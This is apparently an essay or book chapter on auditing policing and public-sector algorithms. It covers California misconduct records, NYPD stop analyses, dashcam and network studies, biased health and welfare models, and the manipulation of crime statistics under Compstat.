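Guatemala's national police left behind millions of sheets of records in a warehouse, which a fire or a change of policy could have made inaccessible at any time. According to HRDAG, its statisticians and volunteers from the American Statistical Association wanted results quickly, so they drew a random sample, using the building's layout to select documents. A random sample is good for estimating how common something is, but it probably won't include the one officer's file that a family is looking for.

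Machine learning software can code every document, photograph or recording in a collection, far more than any group of volunteers could, but it usually codes each one less reliably than a careful person would. Critics who use it therefore spend much of their effort finding out how large the errors are and whether they affect everyone equally.

### California's misconduct files

In 2018 California passed the Right to Know Act, which lets the public request records of police shootings, serious injuries and some kinds of misconduct. The law took effect on 1 January 2019, and journalists sent in hundreds of requests just after midnight, according to Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records*. In August 2025 a coalition of newsrooms, universities and civil-rights groups opened the Police Records Access Project, a public database of about 1.5 million pages from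 nearly 500 agencies (Price 2025, *A New Database on Police Use of Force and Misconduct in California*).

The agencies had sent these files with little to show which ones belonged together. HRDAG's *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* (2025) explains that large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, extracted key facts from each document. The team used these facts, under constant human supervision, to group documents into cases, so that a coroner's report and an internal investigation of the same death appear together. Language models also help with searches. Officers list pepper spray as standard gear in nearly every report, so a plain search for it returns thousands of useless pages. According to HRDAG's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025), the database ranks results by machine-written summaries of each incident, which puts cases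 where an officer used the spray near the top.

The project's most valuable use of software may be its check for missing files, because disclosed documents alone don't show what an agency kept back. California's justice department keeps its own lists of uses of force, deaths in custody and upheld complaints. Algorithms compare these lists with the cases in the database, and staff then ask agencies about any incident that has no file. Current reports that this has turned up thousands more cases that agencies might not otherwise have sent.

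Current also states that "AI does not determine what the public sees," which is too strong. Every search result contains the user's words in the original text, but language models affect which results come first. They also flag files containing home addresses, medical details or victims' names, which the project then withholds. Both uses are sensible, and the second is needed because the agencies failed to remove such details. But a mistaken flag hides a public record, and readers can't notice the mistake because they never see the file.

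People have searched the database more than eight million times, and lawyers have found material in it that could change the outcome of court cases, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Police Records Access Project*. The law limits what anyone can conclude from the database, because agencies must disclose misconduct only when they have upheld certain kinds of complaint, such as dishonesty or sexual misconduct. A department that never upholds complaints will therefore appear to have no misconduct.

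The records are also getting old. In 2026 The Center Square's *California spent millions on a police transparency website* found that the newest case dated from September 2024 and the newest misconduct case from January 2024. Software has made the records less work to read, but agencies can still withhold them, and Lisa Pickoff-White, the project's research director, said her team could not afford to fight every agency that does. The state had given the project $6.87 million, and neither the governor's office nor the university would say whether it would give more.

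### What one small program gets wrong

Work on the same files in 2026 describes in unusual detail how such errors arise. When a Californian police agency investigates an officer, it must notify the officer in writing. The notice dates the investigation and lists the original allegations, but it is usually inside a long scanned file. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a one-megabyte program that scores each of 2.8 million pages from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be the first page of a notice. Andrews trained the program on 1,648 pages labelled by people or by a language model.

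On 462 pages that people had checked and that Andrews had kept out of the training, the program's recall, the share of real notices it finds, was 0.927. Its precision, the share of flagged pages that really are notices, was 0.727. This means it found 101 of the 109 notices and flagged 38 other pages by mistake.

Early versions of the program often confused notices to officers under investigation with notices to witnesses, which have much the same layout and vocabulary. Andrews therefore added features such as whether "you" appears close to "subject" or to "witness". The program gives each feature a single weight, so anyone who has the program can see why it flagged a page. A more complex version scored better at first but lost its advantage on the pages people had checked, because it had learned the labelling patterns of the language model that labelled most of its training data.

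The precision figure does not apply to the whole collection. Andrews had picked pages that were likely to be notices, so almost a quarter of the test pages were notices, while notices are rare in the raw files. If one page in a hundred were a notice and the program erred at the same rates as in the test, it would find 93 of the 100 notices in 10,000 pages. It would also flag 1,066 of the other 9,900 pages, so only 8 per cent of its flags would be correct. The real precision must be higher, since fewer than 9 per cent of all pages scored above even 0.1, but measuring it would require checking a random sample.

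Users can also choose which kind of error to reduce by changing the score above which the program flags a page. A cut-off of 0.42 raises recall to 0.954 and lowers precision to 0.689, while a cut-off of 0.63 gives recall of 0.807 and precision of 0.880. Andrews recommends favouring recall when a person will review the pages, because rejecting a wrong page takes a second but a missed page is lost. For the public database, HRDAG favoured precision because a wrong label there could mislead the public about a real case.

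### What officers say and write

New York police stop forms give only the officer's version, and officers fail to fill in many of them. Body-worn cameras record what was said, but in 2023 the city's officers made about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters, and the court's monitor can review only about 575 encounters a quarter. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, tried to overcome this limit with software that transcribes the audio and looks for patterns in the words.

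New York law distinguishes stops from low-level encounters, in which the person is free to leave and the officer need not file a stop report. An officer who detains someone but labels the video as low-level has therefore made an undocumented stop. The researchers trained models on encounters that retired judges and the monitor's experts had already classified. In the full report, which the monitor, Denerstein (2026), filed with the court in April, the models correctly distinguished documented stops from low-level encounters 91.0 per cent of the time. For undocumented stops the figure was 72.9 per cent, on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent.

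The models' accuracy is too low to convict anyone but high enough to help reviewers find undocumented stops. The retired judges had found a stop in about 3 per cent of the encounters that officers called low-level, or 30 in every 1,000. If the models were right 72.9 per cent of the time about both kinds of encounter, they would flag 22 of the 30 stops and 263 of the other 970 encounters, so only about one flag in thirteen would be correct. But a reviewer who watched those 285 videos would find 22 undocumented stops, compared with eight or nine in 285 videos chosen at random. Similarly, in the monitor's own audits, the quarter of encounters that the models rated most likely to be stops contained over half of the stops that the experts had identified.

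The models also rated low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic people 5 to 11 percentage points more likely to be stops than those with other people, after allowing for local crime and other factors. This could mean that officers detain Black and Hispanic people without recording it. But the transcripts are weak evidence for such a small difference. The automatic ones had about 31 errors per 100 words and often attributed speech to the wrong person. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues also showed that commercial speech recognition made nearly twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers.

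A much simpler count in the same report is more convincing. Police may search someone who agrees to it, and the department's guide tells officers to ask in a way that gets a clear yes or no. Of 1,770 recorded encounters in which officers said they had asked for consent, 46.0 per cent included the word "search" and 12.7 per cent included "consent". Officers often asked whether they could "check" or whether the person would "mind", and answering "no" to the second question can mean agreeing to the search. Even allowing generously for transcription errors, at least three-quarters of the encounters did not include the word "consent". The result is easy to understand, and a court can test it by playing the videos.

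Outsiders could not have started this study. A judge approved it in February 2021, and the report came out more than five years later and used recordings from 2022 to 2024. The police department required transcribers to work inside the camera company's software, and several declined the job, so the researchers had corrected transcripts for only 341 encounters.

Written accounts of stops are easier to process. Abrams and Choi, in *Prose and Cons*, study 1,010,099 stops in a large American city, each with a short explanation by the officer. Lawyers for people who had sued the city read 41,332 of the explanations and judged whether each gave legal grounds for the stop. A language model trained on these judgments matched them 90.1 per cent of the time, but the lawyers approved 80.3 per cent of the stops, so a program that approved every stop would match them that often. The model makes about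 half as many errors as that program would.

When applied to all the stops, the model rated those of Black men 1.6 percentage points more likely to be illegal than those of white men. Abrams and Choi point out that this method avoids the problem with comparing how often searches succeed, because it assesses the grounds for a stop instead of its result. But the method is open to dispute over whose judgments the model learned from. The city's lawyers agreed with the plaintiffs' lawyers on 87.0 per cent of stops, less often than the model did, so the police could fairly say that the model has learned their opponents' view of the law. Officers may also learn to write better explanations without making better stops. Axon, which makes body cameras, already sells a program that drafts police reports from their audio, so software may soon be assessing explanations that other software wrote.

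### Police cars in the background

Records of police stops cover only what happens after a commander has decided where to send officers, and American police rarely publish those decisions. Hao Sheng and colleagues used street photographs to measure surveillance in *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021). They trained software to find cameras on buildings in 16 cities, had people verify each one, and estimated that New York had 10,100 cameras within view of its streets. The city's police reportedly had access to 18,000. The method could not find cameras indoors or out of sight of the road, so it is better for comparing places than for estimating totals.

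In *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) looked for police cars in 24.8 million images of New York from 2020. The images came from Nexar, a company that supplies dashboard cameras to ride-share drivers. Only about 1 per cent of the images contained a police car, so the researchers collected many of their training images near police stations, where the share was about 7 per cent. People marked the police cars in the training images. The trained model flagged 233,596 images as containing a police car. To measure the police presence that residents of each demographic group were likely to see, the researchers weighted each small area by the number of people from that group who lived there.

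The level of police cars varied widely between neighbourhoods. It was 4.28 times the city average in Gramercy, Manhattan, and 0.23 times in Arden Heights-Rossville, Staten Island, though Gramercy is a misleading extreme because it contains a police training centre. The racial differences were far smaller. In residential zones, the level was 1.08 times the average for Black and Hispanic residents, 0.95 for white residents and 0.81 for Asian residents. Commercial zones had nearly twice the city average, so police cars were common both in rich business districts and in poorer residential areas.

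Small errors can distort such comparisons badly, because police cars are so rare. A model flags an image either because it detects a real police car or because it mistakes something else for one:

flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

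Suppose the model flags 2 per cent of images, detects 80 per cent of real police cars, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of images without one. The true share of images with a police car is then 0.01 divided by 0.79, or about 1.3 per cent. About half of the flagged images are mistakes. The table applies the formula to two invented neighbourhoods, with a detection rate of 80 per cent throughout.

| | Images flagged | False-positive rate | Estimated true rate |
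|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood A | 2% | 1% | 1.27% |
| Neighbourhood B | 3% | 1% | 2.53% |
| Neighbourhood A with more lookalike cars | 2% | 1.5% | 0.64% |

B has only one and a half times as many flagged images as A but twice as many real police cars. If A happens to have many white taxis that fool the model, half a percentage point more false positives cuts its estimate in half. This was a real danger, because early versions of the New York model confused police cars with taxis, buses and white saloons. A model that made more of these mistakes in Black neighbourhoods would produce a racial disparity where none existed.

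Franchi and colleagues used a slightly different correction. They multiplied the share of images the model flagged by its precision, then added a small amount for the police cars it missed. This assumes that precision is the same everywhere, but it should be higher where police cars are common, because a larger share of the flagged images there show real ones. The correction therefore tends to understate the gaps between neighbourhoods. The researchers checked that precision was similar in areas with more and fewer Black residents, in richer and poorer areas, and in more and less densely populated ones. The model's overall false positive rate must also have been below 1 per cent, because it flagged only 0.94 per cent of all images.

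The dashcam study does not explain why the police were where they were. It deliberately does not adjust for crime, on the grounds that unequal exposure to police matters whatever causes it and can bias any software trained on arrests. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large cities. They found that police spent 0.36 per cent more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, or about 18 per cent more for a 50-point difference. The disparity remained after they adjusted for density, income and crime. Phone data also cover officers on foot, whom the dashcam model could not detect. Anyone with the same kind of data could also track people who are not police officers.

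New York's police department does not publish its deployment figures and did not explain why to Mehta (2023), who covered the issue in *The NYPD doesn't report where it deploys police*. Franchi and colleagues, who studied deployments using dashcam images, thought the department should publish the figures so that checks on the police are not limited to "only those with 25 million dashcam images." Their study depended on data from Nexar, and access granted by a company is easier to lose than access ordered by a court.

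### Chicago's two networks

The sociologist Andrew Papachristos has used network analysis to study both residents and police officers in Chicago. Papachristos and Christopher Wildeman (2014) studied people in one Chicago community whom police had arrested together. They found that 41 per cent of the community's gun homicides occurred in a network containing less than 4 per cent of its residents. Papachristos hoped that people would use such knowledge to help those in danger of being shot.

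In a 2013 pilot, Chicago's police ranked people by their links, through shared arrests, to homicide victims, and gave commanders a list of 426 names. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND found in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016) that people on the list were no more likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. Only three of the city's next 405 homicide victims were on it. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, which suggests that detectives treated a list of people at risk as a list of suspects. Later versions gave hundreds of thousands of people a score of up to 500, based on factors such as age, arrests and having been shot.

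Researchers later applied network analysis to the police. In 2014 an Illinois appeals court ruled that files on complaints against officers were public, and the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation in Chicago, built a database from them. *The Network Structure of Police Misconduct* (2019), by George Wood, Daria Roithmayr and Papachristos, used complaint records to link officers named in the same complaint, and found that almost half of the city's officers had such a link. *Identifying misconduct-committing officer crews in the Chicago police department* (2022), by Akshay Jain, Rajiv Sinclair and Papachristos, then looked for close-knit groups and detected about 160 possible crews. Their members made up less than 4 per cent of all officers but accounted for about a quarter of complaints about force, the city's payments in lawsuits and police shootings.

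The figure for complaints is partly circular, because the researchers had used complaints to find the crews. Payments and shootings are better evidence, though some arose from the same incidents. It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond serious misconduct. In their data on ordinary stops, Abrams and Choi calculated that replacing the worst half of officers with average ones would reduce illegal stops by only 2.5 percentage points, so a department could break up every crew and still stop many people without good reason.

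Both methods risk guilt by association. An officer can be named in a complaint because of what a partner did, and a resident can have been arrested with someone whose later murder had nothing to do with them. The methods differ much more in their consequences than in their mathematics. Police could visit residents on the list, and in 2020 the city's inspector general criticised the scores for being unreliable and for counting arrests that had not led to convictions. Officers in a suspected crew faced no automatic penalty, because the researchers had no power over them.

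Residents also had little chance to contest their scores, because the police did not tell most of them they had one and resisted requests for the formula. The department stopped using the scores in November 2019, after RAND's finding and years of criticism. Officers accused of misconduct, by contrast, have a union, lawyers and a formal procedure for answering the charge, and the complaint files remain open to anyone who wants to repeat or dispute the research. Chicago's experience suggests that a risky inference does less harm when the people it concerns are powerful and the data are public.

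### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can make accurate predictions and still treat people unfairly if it predicts the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments to people with complex needs. Its makers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care.

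The algorithm used predicted cost as a substitute for medical need. Sick people need expensive treatment, but Black patients in the hospital's data cost about 1,800 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it gave a Black patient with diabetes and heart disease a lower score than an equally ill white patient who saw doctors more often. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

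The researchers calculated what would happen if hospitals replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase measures the disparity, and no actual model achieved it. The researchers also trained new models on the same records, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

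The choice between predicting cost and predicting illness depends on an institution's aims, and neither target is a mathematical error. An insurer might predict cost to avoid large bills, while a hospital might predict illness in order to treat it. The choice resembles that of weights in a price index, except that patients had no way of knowing anyone had made it. The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The company and the researchers then experimented with combining predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

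The researchers could show all this because they had the hospital's records of the algorithm's inputs, its scores and how ill the patients later were. If a critic with only the scores had pointed out that fewer Black patients were selected, the company could have replied that Black patients were healthier. A critic who had the code but no medical records would have found no mention of race.

### Welfare scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

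From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consultancy Accenture built the first version. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked authorities across Europe how similar systems worked. Rotterdam eventually supplied its model and the data behind it, while most others refused comparable access. Lighthouse and the magazine *WIRED* could then change one fact about an invented person and see how it affected the score, which they could not have done with only a description of the system.

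The results appeared in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including the length of their last romantic relationship and caseworkers' impressions of them. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking little Dutch could all raise someone's score. The city did not include ethnicity, but language can be a proxy for it. The choice of target was a problem here too, because Rotterdam had trained the model on the results of earlier investigations, which did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes on a form. A person who struggles with Dutch paperwork may well make more mistakes, and the model would then count that difficulty as a sign of fraud.

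Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, which assessed new welfare applications using 15 characteristics and left out gender, age and nationality. The city consulted experts and tested the model for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Developers then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, which removed most of the disparity on the old data.

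In 2023 Amsterdam tested the corrected Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that year. Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in June 2025, with the city's cooperation. Smart Check's failure is stronger evidence than Rotterdam's against using models to choose which applications to investigate, because Amsterdam had followed most of the critics' usual advice. It doesn't prove that a fair model is impossible, because the pilot was short and few people were wrongly flagged, so the differences between groups could be partly due to chance.

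Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, opposed the project before the pilot and questioned why the city was looking so hard for fraud among poor people. Auditors can't answer that question by comparing error rates between groups, because doing so assumes that the city should be scoring applicants at all.

### Why public bodies cancel systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand and colleagues examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The most common reason, in about half the cases, was doubt about whether the system worked. Protest, critical reporting and lawsuits were also common factors, usually in combination. A later chapter by Beresford, Muis and colleagues in *Practitioner Interventions in Data Power*, to which Redden contributed, describes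 criticism and mobilisation by civil society as often crucial in removing harmful systems.

These reasons are hard to separate. An official who wants to end an unpopular project may find it easier to call it ineffective than to admit that protesters were right, and protesters may be the reason anyone checked whether it worked. Redden and colleagues studied only systems that public bodies had stopped. Systems that survived may have faced just as much criticism, so the study can't show how often criticism succeeds.

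Both Dutch cities stopped using their systems before the most detailed audits were published. Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021, after the city's audit office had warned about bias, and journalists published their analysis two years later. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check about a year and a half before the articles about it appeared. Internal auditors and a representative council had a better chance of affecting the outcome because they could raise objections while officials were still deciding.

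Outside audits may still discourage other cities from buying similar software. But they depend on access, and the authorities that grant it take a risk. Amsterdam opened its records and its failure was widely reported, while governments that refused Lighthouse's requests avoided the same scrutiny. Officials who have read about Amsterdam have a good reason to refuse access unless the law requires disclosure.

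## How police crime figures are produced and adjusted

In the lawsuit over New York's stops, both sides measured crime with police records but chose different ones. Such figures describe recorded crime, meaning the offences that police enter in their files rather than the offences people commit. Police chiefs cite them as proof of success, politicians argued over Washington's figures in 2025, and developers train forecasting software on them. Several people handle an offence before it appears in a published figure, and some of them benefit if it is left out.

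### From an offence to a rate

Police crime figures depend first on someone reporting the crime. *Beyond the Headlines* (Blau, 2026), a guide to New York's statistics, explains why reporting varies by offence. Car owners report thefts because they have to cancel the registration and claim insurance. A murder leaves a body, which a medical examiner also records. Victims of burglary and assault often don't go to the police, and criminologists trust the figure for rape least of all. These offences, along with robbery and thefts of $1,000 or more, make up the seven "index" crimes that the city uses to judge its police. A change in the law can also affect a count. Reported rapes rose by 16 per cent in 2025, which the police attributed largely to a wider legal definition.

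An officer then has to write a report. Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York officer, secretly recorded his supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who would not come back to the station. Turning these reports away broke the department's rules, but it is hard to detect later because it leaves no false document.

The next step is classification. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) reports a survey in which retired officers described several ways to move an offence out of the index. A burglary could be recorded as a trespass, and a stolen wallet as lost property. One officer had seen a clear robbery split into a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours. But some cases are hard to classify even for honest staff. A damaged door, for example, may be evidence of an attempted burglary or only of vandalism.

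The last step is adding up the reports, and staff can leave some out. Inspectors from the interior ministry examined police files in Paris. Their report, *L'enregistrement des plaintes par les forces de sécurité intérieure* (Gagneron, Ledorh and colleagues, 2014), found that staff could keep a complaint out of the statistics by giving it a multiplier of zero. The setting was meant for complaints that turned out not to involve an offence. Staff used it for 15,000 to 20,000 complaints a year in 2011 and 2012, or 6 to 8 per cent of recorded offences, and most of these clearly belonged in the monthly return. In one district, staff also deleted nearly 7,000 statistical forms in 2012, at least a thousand of them wrongly.

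Statisticians divide the total by the number of residents to get a rate, although commuters and tourists can be victims too. The total may still change. Hall (2026) warns in *Reality Check* that crime in New York may be worse than the police first announce.

The invented example below follows 10,000 offences in each of two years. Victims behave the same way in both years, but the police are slightly less thorough at every later step in the second year.

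| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offences committed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Victims tell the police | 6,000 (60%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| An officer writes a report | 5,700 (95%) | 5,400 (90%) |
| The report keeps its serious category | 5,130 (90%) | 4,590 (85%) |
| Staff include it in the total | 5,130 (100%) | 4,498 (98%) |

Recorded crime can fall by 12 per cent while the number of victims stays the same, if police leave out a larger share of offences than they did the year before. If they left out the same share every year, the published totals would be too low, but the percentage change would be correct.

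### Compstat and its spread

William Bratton, then New York's police commissioner, introduced Compstat in 1994. Accounts differ on whether the name is short for "compare statistics" or "computer statistics". Precinct commanders gathered figures on local crime, and analysts mapped them by computer. At regular meetings, senior chiefs questioned the commanders about the figures and what they had done in response, and the commanders' careers depended on their answers. Didier's *From Sensors to Sentinel* quotes one of Bratton's assistants, who wrote that the department replaced more than three-quarters of precinct commanders within 18 months.

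Compstat had a sensible purpose, since a commander who can see that robberies cluster around one subway station can send officers there. Recorded crime fell quickly, but Zimring (2011), in *The City that Became Safe*, rates the system only "probably effective", because about half of the city's fall was part of a national decline and New York had also hired thousands of officers.

Other cities copied Compstat anyway. In a 2011 survey that Eterno and colleagues cite, 79 per cent of the 166 American police agencies that replied were using it. Didier and Bruno list Mexico City, Caracas and Santiago among its imitators abroad. According to *“Compstat” in Paris* (Didier, 2015), Paris adopted a version in the 2000s that was meant to make officers take more initiative and answer for their results. In *Police performance regimes and police activity*, de Maillard (2018) found that London's police held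 similar review meetings but used a wider range of indicators than Paris.

In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Under Compstat, for example, a commander can lower the number of recorded robberies by preventing some, which is slow and partly a matter of luck, or by getting officers to record fewer, which is quick and certain. The chiefs at headquarters cannot tell from the total which method the commander used. The temptation to under-record also grows with success, because this year's low figure becomes the standard for next year, when the easiest improvements have already been made.

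Britain's government tried to loosen the pressure that targets put on police forces. It had set annual targets since the mid-1990s. In 2008 it cut them to one, public confidence, and in 2010 it abolished that too. But managers still had to account for their figures at internal meetings when Savage and De Maillard interviewed 66 people in the London and Hampshire forces between 2012 and 2014 for *Les détectives dans la cage de fer néo-managériale* (2017). Some officers thought the targets and close monitoring improved their work, while others thought they hindered it.

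In Paris, from about 2008, the directorate in charge of local policing set each district's monthly crime figure in advance. Staff stopped recording offences before the end of the month and carried the rest over to the next. Some districts could not clear these offences the following month and built up a rolling backlog. A new police prefect stopped the practice in August 2012, when 5,393 offences were waiting to be recorded. Most were added to the statistics within a few months, and the inspectors could not show that this particular scheme had kept any out permanently.

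The inspectors also checked 2,204 case files from June 2012 and June 2013. Between 17 and 23 per cent were obviously in the wrong category, and burglaries were undercounted by 15 per cent in June 2012 and 17 per cent in June 2013. The inspectors had deliberately chosen the kinds of offence most open to abuse, so these percentages do not apply to all crime. Some of the errors were honest mistakes by poorly trained clerks. The inspectors warned that better recording would make crime appear to rise, which gives any police chief who inherits bad figures a reason not to correct them.

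### What retired New York officers knew

New York's police did not give outsiders this kind of access to their files. In 2005 the head of a city anti-corruption commission resigned after the department refused to show him its crime reports and the mayor declined to overrule it. John Eterno, a former officer, and Eli Silverman, an academic who had earlier written favourably about Compstat, therefore surveyed retired officers. Their first survey covered about 500 people of captain's rank and above, according to their article in HuffPost. The New York Times pointed out that the survey did not measure how often crime figures were manipulated, and that none of the respondents admitted to manipulating them.

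For their second survey, Eterno and Silverman worked with the criminologist Arvind Verma. In March 2012 they emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks, using addresses from the department's database of retirees. Of these, 1,962 (48 per cent) replied, and the researchers analysed 1,770 responses after removing people who had retired before 1981 or gave no usable date. The main question was whether the officer personally knew of any instance in which crime reports were changed to make the numbers look better. Officers also rated, from 1 to 10, how much pressure precinct staff had been under to do various things.

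| Year of retirement | Knew of changed reports | Pressure to downgrade index crimes | Pressure to report crime accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 (before Compstat) | 30.3% | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 5.63 | 5.28 |

The timing of these results does not quite fit the common claim that Compstat made officers cheat. The second group retired during Compstat's first eight years, yet it differs from the first by only four percentage points, which could be chance. The large increase is in the third group. Eterno and colleagues suggest that a useful system became a numbers game once further falls in crime were hard to achieve. The answers on pressure are consistent with this. At first, officers felt more pressure both to reduce crime and to record it accurately, but in the last group the pressure for accuracy had fallen back and the pressure to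 downgrade crimes had grown.

The survey asked officers whether they knew of altered reports, which they could have learned about from a colleague, but it is also often misreported. Didier writes that more than half of the officers who retired after 2002 said they had changed their own reports. The survey also does not show how many reports were false, because an officer who knew of a single altered report in a twenty-year career would have answered yes. However, 28 per cent of those who retired after 2002 said they knew of five or more.

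Officers may also have forgotten some events. Someone who retired in 1985 was recalling events from at least 27 years earlier, and forgetting alone could make manipulation seem more common in recent years. The periods also overlap, because an officer who retired in 2003 might have been describing 1996. Members of the database had volunteered to help the department in emergencies, which suggests some loyalty to it, but officers with a grievance may have been more eager to answer.

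Other evidence makes it hard to dismiss the survey. The department's own investigators confirmed Schoolcraft's allegations in a confidential report that a journalist obtained. A committee of former federal prosecutors, appointed by the police commissioner, reported in 2013 that "egregious" errors persisted in certain precincts even though supervisors were supposed to check every report. The committee reviewed only the auditing system, not the crime reports, so nobody outside the department knows what share of the reports was wrong.

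### Checking the fall from outside

Franklin Zimring, a law professor, checked police crime figures against records that the police did not control. In Scientific American's interview *The City That Became Safe*, he compared the police to umpires who also coach one of the teams. Police homicide counts fell by 82 per cent over 19 years, and health officials' separate counts followed almost exactly the same trend. Police reported a 94 per cent fall in car theft, and the most complete insurance data showed a fall of just over 90 per cent.

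There is no second count of robberies to compare with the police figures, so Zimring used killings committed during robberies. If the police had been hiding large numbers of robberies, these killings should have fallen less than recorded robberies did, but they fell more. This check is weaker than the other two because robberies can become less deadly for other reasons, such as better emergency care.

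The decline is also so large that underrecording is unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose police records show an 80 per cent fall, but officers went from recording every reported offence to recording only half. Crime would still have fallen by 60 per cent. With a 17 per cent undercount, like the one for burglary in Paris, the true fall would be about 76 per cent. To invent the whole decline, officers would have had to hide most of the city's crime, and the survey shows no sign of that. By 2001, when reported crime was already down by more than 60 per cent, knowledge of altered reports was barely more common than before Compstat.

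But Zimring's checks cover the offences that are hardest to hide. Assault is easier to downgrade, and the outside evidence on it conflicts with the police figures. Eterno and colleagues cite city health data showing that emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline. I would not rely heavily on the health data either.

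The same source lists only 224 visits for gun assaults in 1999, a year when the city had more than 600 murders, so it must leave out many patients. Better hospital record-keeping may also account for some of the rise.

The large fall in New York's crime is therefore real, but small yearly changes in assault or theft figures are much less reliable. NYPD (2026) announced 253 murders for the first 11 months of 2026, a record low, and a 6.2 per cent fall in major crime. Police could hardly hide many murders, but a slight change in recording habits could produce a 6 per cent fall in other recorded major crimes. Tissera (2026), in *NYC Council probes NYPD stats*, reported that city council members questioned the department's data in September. The department audits its index crime figures but, Blau notes, does not publish the audits.

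### Bending the rules and exposing it

Didier and Bruno count both adjusting figures and exposing the adjustment as statactivism, at two different levels. Someone has to code an event before anyone can count it, and institutions usually leave this to staff near the bottom of the hierarchy. The rules don't settle every case, so these staff have some leeway. A coder whose managers judge her by the figures can use that leeway to defend herself. In Didier and Bruno's words, "she emancipates herself". They add that superiors bend rules too, but can do so openly and call it flexibility. They therefore object that Eterno and Silverman, by asking about unethical behaviour, condemn what may be only self-defence.

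On the second level, someone adds up these hidden adjustments and shows that they are common enough to discredit the institution's results. The typical team is a police officer and a sociologist, because only insiders see the adjustments and outsiders can publish them more easily. Eterno and Silverman are one such team. In France, the gendarmerie officer Jean-Hugues Matelly and the sociologist Christian Mouhanna published a book on police figures in 2007. Such teams can argue that crime has not fallen as officials say and that the state can mislead the public. The New York survey supports the second claim much better than the first.

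The second level is clearly disclosure, but it is more doubtful that the first is emancipation. Officers are under real pressure. Didier mentions a young French policewoman who killed herself in 2011 and left a letter that blamed the pressure of statistics, among other things. An officer who reclassifies a theft to avoid a humiliating meeting does gain some relief. But the chiefs get the number they demanded, and because the target appears to work, they have good reason to keep it. In Paris, the clerks who held offences back at the end of the month were carrying out headquarters' policy.

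Downgrading an offence relieves the officer but also harms the victim, since Didier acknowledges that police put fewer resources into investigating it. The victim, who seldom sees how the police classified the case, can't object. Pressure can also lead officers to generate numbers. In *Juking the Stats*, Moskos (2010), a criminologist and former Baltimore officer, observes that commanders who cannot show a fall in crime need other figures, such as arrests, to show activity. An officer who meets that demand with a needless arrest harms a person with far less power.

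Some uses of the leeway are harmless. The artist Julien Prévieux taught officers from a Paris anti-crime squad to turn local crime complaints into elaborate drawings, which galleries exhibited, and they agreed to split any proceeds equally. Nobody lost a police investigation because of it. So it seems fairer to judge each case by whom the officer's freedom harms than to call all rule-bending emancipation, and most downgrading fails that test.

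If bending the rules frees officers, exposing the practice takes that freedom away, because managers respond by supervising them more closely. The Paris inspectors, for example, wanted station heads to read every complaint and check its classification. The word "emancipation" fits Schoolcraft better than the officers who quietly changed reports, since he criticised his superiors and took the risk himself. He sued the city, and Eterno and colleagues' study became an exhibit in the case.

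## How figures become grounds for police action

Errors in recorded crime affect more than the annual totals, because police use the same records to decide where to go next. An analyst or a program ranks streets by past burglaries, or people by past arrests. Commanders then treat a high rank as a reason to act, and usually set the cutoff at the number of streets their officers can cover that night. If they can cover twenty, the twenty-first street gets no patrol, though it may have had only one burglary fewer than the twentieth. Officers on patrol stop and arrest people, and their reports go into the next ranking.

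Officers can also cite a place's reputation for crime to justify what they do once they arrive, as they did by checking the "high crime area" box on New York's stop forms.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

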